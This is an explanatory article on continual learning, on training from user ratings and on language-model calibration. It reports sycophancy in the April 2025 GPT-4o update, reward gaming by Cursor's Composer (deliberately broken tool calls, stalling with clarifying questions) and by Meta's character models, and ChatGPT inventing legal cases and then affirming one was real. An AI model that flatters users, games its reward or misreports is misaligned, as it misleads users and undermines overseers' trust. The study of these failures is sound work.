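Lin and colleagues also had to pretrain a model with the memory layer. Goyal and colleagues instead added memory layers to a finished model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Replacing three of its feed-forward layers made the model much worse at first. They repaired it by training the new layers on general conversations. The repaired model learned trivia quickly, while full fine-tuning taught it less and damaged its ability to solve maths problems. Goyal and colleagues' new rule for choosing memory slots helped with one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting with the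 other.

Google researchers have instead designed models in which one part keeps changing during use. Their Titans design runs a small memory network beside the main model and updates the memory network's weights when the text is surprising. A later design, Hope, has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new material while slow ones retain the old. In one test, a model had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text it was given. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was introduced. With three speeds of memory, it nearly recovered its original performance.

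The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu objects that people still have to prepare the training material and decide what the model should learn, whereas a person at work does both without help.

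### How much does the missing ability matter?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He complains that a model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from an interview, but he can't help it improve over months as he would a human editor. In a summary of his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that AI companies would have no reason to pay for specialised training in skills such as using Excel if a system that could learn those skills at work were close. The argument is suggestive, but a company might reasonably pay for both the training and work on such a system, since trained skills earn money now.

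Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, shares the diagnosis. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he argued that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Ojha's commentary on the interview, likens Sutskever's future superintelligence to an exceptionally able 15-year-old who starts work with a great capacity to learn but without a full store of knowledge. On this view, learning after release is a central part of intelligence that current models lack.

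Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described in-context learning as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job, and pointed out that a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. Together with broad knowledge from training, this "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he was not certain. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that an AI editor as good as a human with six months' experience would arrive in one to three years.

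Much of their disagreement was about programming. Patel argued that coding agents had improved quickly because a codebase is a written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supported his case, since the model could read the codebase and learn what a new employee would need six months to absorb. Both can be right, and the outcome for other jobs then depends on how much of the knowledge is written down. Most of an editor's sense of Patel's taste is unwritten, but Amodei suggested that a model could study past edits and ask questions.

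Patel and Amodei also disagreed about longer context windows. Patel said that window sizes had barely grown for two years and that models used very long contexts less well. He was wrong about the sizes, since Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted about two million tokens. The Berkeley-led team's Gmail tests partly support his second point. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a million-token window, completed 7% of three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window an eighth of that size, completed 30%. But Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, so the window may have had little to do with the difference. Amodei regards both length and quality as engineering problems that developers can solve by training on longer texts.

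Others doubt that longer contexts can be enough. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a fixed model could not infer some new ideas from its context, however long that context is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, takes nearly the opposite view in his newsletter Interconnects. He considers Patel's complaint a systems problem that companies can solve by giving models better access to a user's files and history. He expected better tools for this in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

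Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The year's test suites do not support this prediction, and the main commercial models still run on fixed weights. Patel does not expect a sudden solution. In a passage quoted by readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts diminishing returns even after agents can learn at work, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn most of what the next thousand could discover. Amodei's estimate of a year or two runs until February 2028.

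## The GPT-4o update that learned from users' ratings

People's reactions to one version of a model can help shape the weights of the next. This went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had been trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

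In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also learned from users, but more slowly and through a training run that the company controlled.

### From a rating to new weights

Clicking thumbs-up adds a record to a database without changing the model, and the developer decides later whether to train on that record. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta carried out the remaining steps. It used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The team collected a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one.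 Researchers call this a reward model, because its scores serve as the reward in later training.

The team then trained a larger model. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, the reward model picked the best, and training made similar answers more likely. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tried each on at least a million prompts from real users.

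| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, in one case to a user who had just greeted it. The 28% rise amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone.

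Meta was more cautious with the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, thins out near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then compare replies, and their choices supply the main reward. The team found users' reactions too noisy to use as the main reward, and in the end used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples.

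Even so, when the twelfth version was tested in the public trial, the time and effort that active users put into the characters fell by 2.9%. A reward model had scored this version's responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Training had taught the model to raise its reward score more than to satisfy users. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

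### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ChatGPT's models change between named releases. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

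The April update combined changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

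It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports the obvious test of repeating the training without the ratings and comparing the two models.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and other qualities, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time but had not explicitly asked the company's expert testers to look for it. Some testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and user response, and released the update.

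The user trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

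OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a release even when the metrics are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce subtle updates too. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little. In its earlier account, OpenAI also said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. This is harder to measure than a thumbs-up because a user may need months to find out whether advice was good.

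### How approval can produce flattery

Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a café, and an arithmetic mistake in her plan hides a loss. One answer corrects the mistake and another praises the plan. The developer's main reward gives the correction a slightly higher score, but users more often give the praise a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main reward | Share of thumbs-up | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 50% |
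|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Praises the plan | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The correction scores higher than the praise when ratings make up 20% of the total, but the praise scores higher at 50%, even though the main reward has not changed and most users also approved of the correction. The switch happens once ratings exceed a third of the total.

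Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the effect of such a reward on the model:

p_new(y) = p_old(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here p_old(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, r(y) is its total reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model praised the plan 20% of the time before this training and β is 20, the first weighting reduces praise to 10% and the second raises it to 40%. A larger β would widen the difference. A model that almost never praised the plan before would change much less.

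Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so the same kind of training can also teach a model to correct people.

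They propose penalizing answers that endorse a false belief. In the café example with ratings at 50%, a penalty of 0.05 would keep praise at its original 20%. Agreement is hard to detect, though, since users often only imply what they believe and a model can endorse it by leaving something out. The team also conjectures, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, as is the case with ChatGPT's ratings.

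A Meta study suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than the GPT-4o update might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement.

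Some cases were worse than the average. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer match to ChatGPT's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a collection full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

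### Cursor's updates every two hours

Cursor, a code editor, trains on its users' reactions far more often than OpenAI did. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

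0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

The training method requires reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older one don't show how the current model behaves. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and prepares the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. It receives over 400 million requests a day, so data arrives quickly. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly learned to leave out unwanted ones.

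This is much easier to learn from users than how to give good advice. A programmer can usually judge a few lines of code at once, and often finds out within minutes if they don't work. The café owner may not discover her mistake for a year, long after she has rated the answer.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a trial, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the project, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

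Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. At another stage, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems. The team argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit serves as a bug report. But this depends on users noticing the exploit, and the people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it.

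### When the tested model is no longer in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety test results would become outdated if a model learned continuously while in use. In its example, a hypothetical coding assistant passes a test by refusing to write malicious software. After its release, some users, mostly security professionals or frustrated programmers with legitimate requests, object to refusals. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant learns to comply when someone objects. After six months, it may help people it would have refused on the day of the test, even though no one has attacked it.

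Deliberate attacks could have the same result. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns of data poisoning, in which malicious users supply material meant to corrupt training.

Meta's experiment with hearts is a small real example of the pressure on refusals. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, and the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate ones. The rate of unsafe answers on Meta's test prompts rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the smaller weight on hearts and to 12.7% with the larger, even though a separate safety reward discouraged such answers.

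The GPT-4o episode is weaker support for the argument. OpenAI tested the same model it released, and the tests missed the problem because none of them measured it. But more frequent updates would have made the problem harder to catch. The only warning came from experts who spent time talking to the model, and nobody could repeat that work for a new version every five hours. Cursor relies on automated tests between versions, and GPT-4o had done well on its automated tests.

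A system's behaviour can also change after release while its weights stay fixed. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count adaptation within a conversation and saved notes as continual learning, alongside changes to the weights. By this definition, ChatGPT with memory already learns after release, and differently for each user. One consequence is more inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised it by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A test without a profile would miss this increase.

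### Proposals for testing a changing system

The simplest proposal is to repeat the tests after every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends a fixed set of requests, to reveal what has changed, and a fresh set, to cover new situations. It measures drift between versions t and t+1 as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 requests switch from a refusal to an answer, D is 0.03, and someone should inspect those 30. The measure would have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because an honest answer and a flattering one are both answers. *RADE* therefore pairs it with a separate score for correctness.

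The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation once a model has drifted past a set limit, and keeping logs of what it learned from users. Developers might also store safety behaviour in parts of the model that later learning cannot change. A model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests, so repeated testing may make it good at passing them. The initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but current methods for studying a model's internals are designed for models that stay the same.

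Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes over time. Before release, many copies of the system would interact with simulated users over many sessions. At intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and its tendency to refuse, flatter or deceive. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a system in real use will change, so that the operator could pause its learning or restore an earlier version in time.

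The forecasts may not work. Small differences in what two copies experience could grow until the copies behave very differently, as small errors grow in weather forecasting. A system might also settle into a bad pattern that none of the simulated users triggered. Nobody yet knows whether real systems behave this way. The team suggests testing this with the memory features already in use, before developers release models that change their own weights. It also recommends learning rules that keep changes small and predictable.

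### The case for learning from users

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system which still receives useful feedback after release should keep learning from it. They write about reinforcement learning in general, and their examples include Cursor Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that learned from each match between a driver and a passenger. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before introducing the system everywhere, Lyft alternated between matching methods in live service to measure the difference.

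On safety, Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system also becomes dangerous as the world changes, as when a language model gives outdated medical advice. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learner misbehaves. They also accept that some systems have nothing to gain, such as a program that already plays perfect checkers.

The paper's argument applies only where the feedback "exists and can be trusted", and much of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds. A completed ride is good evidence of a successful match. The paper also lists click-through rates as reliable feedback, but people click on things they later regret. Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness, so even a large number of them can measure the wrong thing.

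### What "does not learn from its experience" leaves out

OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 does not learn from its experience is accurate for a deployed model but misleading for a product whose developer replaces the model but keeps the name. Users' reactions to earlier answers helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o, and user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to remove it.

Ratings also carry little information. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a letter addressed to Ana Ruiz, the former mayor of Port Ellery, the rating records that something was wrong but doesn't name her successor, Tom Okafor. Training on it might make the model more hesitant or apologetic, but wouldn't teach it that Okafor succeeded her, so the user may have to correct the same error again next week. Ratings are better at changing a model's manner, because every answer has a tone and thousands of users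 react to it in similar ways. A widely shared liking for praise can therefore change the next version for everyone.

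## Does a model know when it is wrong? GPT-4's calibration and later tests

The other limitations OpenAI listed for GPT-4 would do less harm if the model were not also confidently wrong. A user could cope with an old cutoff, for example, if the model's answers sounded less certain whenever its information might be out of date.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Such a model can still make many mistakes, but it is rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

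### Calculating the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the mayors of small towns.

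| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095, so the model's confidence is off by 9.5 percentage points on average. It is overconfident when nearly sure and underconfident when doubtful. The formula ignores the direction of each gap because the two errors would otherwise partly cancel.

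A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users find its errors. The model got 71 answers right, so if it had stated 71% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the user could not have told which 29 to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, gives a more extreme example, in which a model invents every answer, states 0% confidence each time and has no calibration error. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the confidence is useless and 1 if the separation is perfect.

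### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training.

Each question has four options, labelled A to D, and the model gives each letter a probability of being the next token. OpenAI grouped these probabilities and checked how often the options in each group were correct. Because the chart covers all four options, 0.074 may understate the calibration error for the answers the model would choose. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 95% and is right 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points. If the other three options share the remaining probability and the remaining correct answers equally, the gap for each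 is only 5 points, and the average over all four is 7.5.

Pretraining encourages calibration because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that, among questions the model cannot tell apart, the answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Giving A a probability of 0.7 produces an average loss of 0.61. Giving it 0.95 raises the average to 0.93, because the loss is very high whenever the answer is B.

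Training on preferences does not penalise exaggeration in the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. One was only pretrained, and another was trained further on example answers, using the same kind of loss. Both were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained on preferences between answers. Most benchmarks also reward guessing, because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

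### What readers can tell from the prose

ChatGPT's users do not see the probabilities behind its sentences. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested whether people could judge a model's reliability from its explanations. For GPT-3.5, the model's own probabilities had an ECE of 0.104, while readers' estimates of the chance that it was right had an ECE of 0.264. The readers' AUROC was 0.589, not much better than chance, compared with 0.751 for the model's probabilities. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the readers' ECE fell to about 0.15.

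Asking the model whether it is right does not solve this problem. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. On 1 March 2023, his firm filed a document citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), ChatGPT first gave only general statements about the law, but when Schwartz asked for cases, it "complied by making them up".

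One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, three real judges and a citation that leads to a different case. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of this exchange. In May he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him, but in June he told the court that he had asked only after the court raised possible sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. ChatGPT's reply may therefore not have contributed to the filing. Castel found that Schwartz and the colleague who signed the filing had acted in bad faith, and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. The exchange still shows why asking a model whether a case it described is real is a poor test. The model answers by predicting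 more text, with its own description of the case already in the context window, without necessarily looking anything up.

The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in this format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

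### Invented citations since Mata

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported eleven months earlier. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so the full number of fake citations is larger. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

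The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The most recent figures may still rise, because he also finds older cases. The 712 cases known in December 2025 and all those he has dated to 2026 add up to only 2,102, so he has probably added more than 200 older cases since that December.

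Retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Checking citations outside the model is more reliable. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. The software cannot check whether a real case supports the argument, so Hicks recommends that someone still read the case.

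### Three signals of confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in three main ways. The table shows what each might produce when a model names Ana Ruiz as mayor of Port Ellery.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to its answer | 0.93 for "Ruiz" |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model to write down its confidence | "95%" |
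| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and compare the answers | 19 out of 20 name Ruiz |

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation to obtain if the developer makes them available. They work best when the answer is a single letter or word. A longer answer can express the same fact in many ways, so a low probability may mean only that the model could have worded it differently.

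Any chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage, but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that the number may reflect habits from training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding text. Models also tend to round. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

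Measuring agreement among a model's answers does not depend on the model's description of itself. Software first has to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Ana Ruiz" and "Mayor Ruiz". The larger problem is that researchers may need the model to answer each question a hundred times.

All three signals can fail together when a fact has changed. If Ruiz resigned after the model's cutoff, the model may still assign her name a high probability, output a confidence of 95% and produce her name in nearly every attempt.

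### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of fields, requires models to give a confidence percentage with each answer. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. Every model in the original study was poorly calibrated.

In April 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 seemed to do much better. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three other OpenAI models. The paper also calculated the error each model would have had if its stated confidence had been a random number from 0 to 100.

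| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

o3 did not do significantly better than random numbers, and the three other models did much worse. On a test where a model is right only a fifth of the time, lower confidence reduces the error even if the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers found no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy.

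They then tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, to see whether it was just less confident in general. It got 96.7% right, but its average stated confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24%. When the prompt also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, the calibration error fell to 9% and accuracy barely changed, although o3 did not give the explanation. A published calibration score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

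### AA-Omniscience and the decision to abstain

Users often need to know only whether a model will decline a question it cannot answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system took each question's short, exact answer from an authoritative source. Models have no web access, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and explains that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers.

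The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. A correct answer thus earns one point, a wrong one costs a point, and an abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is q, a guess earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so a model should answer only when q is above 50%. Under ordinary exam scoring, any guess with q above zero is worth making.

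The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, i/(p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a score of 4.8, despite its lower accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by refusing every question.

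The leading scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with models from earlier rankings. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published accuracies and scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Score | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
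|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the earlier models, mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't know an answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Scores have therefore probably risen more since 2025 than the table shows, and the hallucination rates are not strictly comparable.

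Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Fable 5.2, run at different settings, has the three highest overall scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can have an accuracy much above 65%. At 65% accuracy, a Gemini model would give only one or two wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with twelve for Fable 5.2, but it would leave many more unanswered. The benchmark subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A lawyer checking a citation might weight wrong answers ten times as heavily and prefer the Gemini model.

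However, a low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' previous ranking, 1%, probably because it declined most of the questions.

### What reasoning does to confidence

The effect of reasoning before an answer depends on the confidence signal. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared all three signals in models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. With reasoning, agreement among repeated answers had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16. Reasoning made token probabilities less reliable in most cases, and in one case their ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. By the time the model writes its answer, the context window contains its reasoning for that answer, so a high probability may show only that the answer follows from the reasoning.

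Reasoning does not always improve calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes cases in which the most common answer was almost always correct but individual attempts varied, so agreement among attempts understated the model's accuracy. According to the paper, a model is calibrated in this sense when it can predict the spread of its answers before it starts to write, which it can't do if the answer depends on a long calculation.

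Studies of the confidence that models state as percentages seem to conflict. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models than in others. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* varied the amount of reasoning through prompts and found that reasoning inflates stated confidence. Both findings can be true, because a model can get better at giving right answers higher percentages than wrong ones while its percentages are too high overall.

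The timing of the question also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning from its confidence afterwards. If a model solves a certain maths problem in six attempts out of ten, the right confidence before it starts is 60%. After an attempt, an ideal model would state close to 100% if its solution was correct and close to 0% if it was wrong.

Developers can train models to express their confidence more accurately. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for high confidence in right answers and penalised it for high confidence in wrong ones. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The researchers examined the network's internals and concluded that the pretrained model already contained a signal of its uncertainty, and that training mainly improved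 how it put that signal into words.

This kind of training can stall if the model starts by stating nearly the same high percentage every time, because it never tries the lower numbers that the reward would favour. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a preliminary stage that teaches the model to state a wider range of percentages, based on its success in repeated attempts. The method improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

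### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Early evidence suggested that GPT-4's confidence might be a good guide to its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined the probabilities that models gave to their chosen answers on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's probability averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

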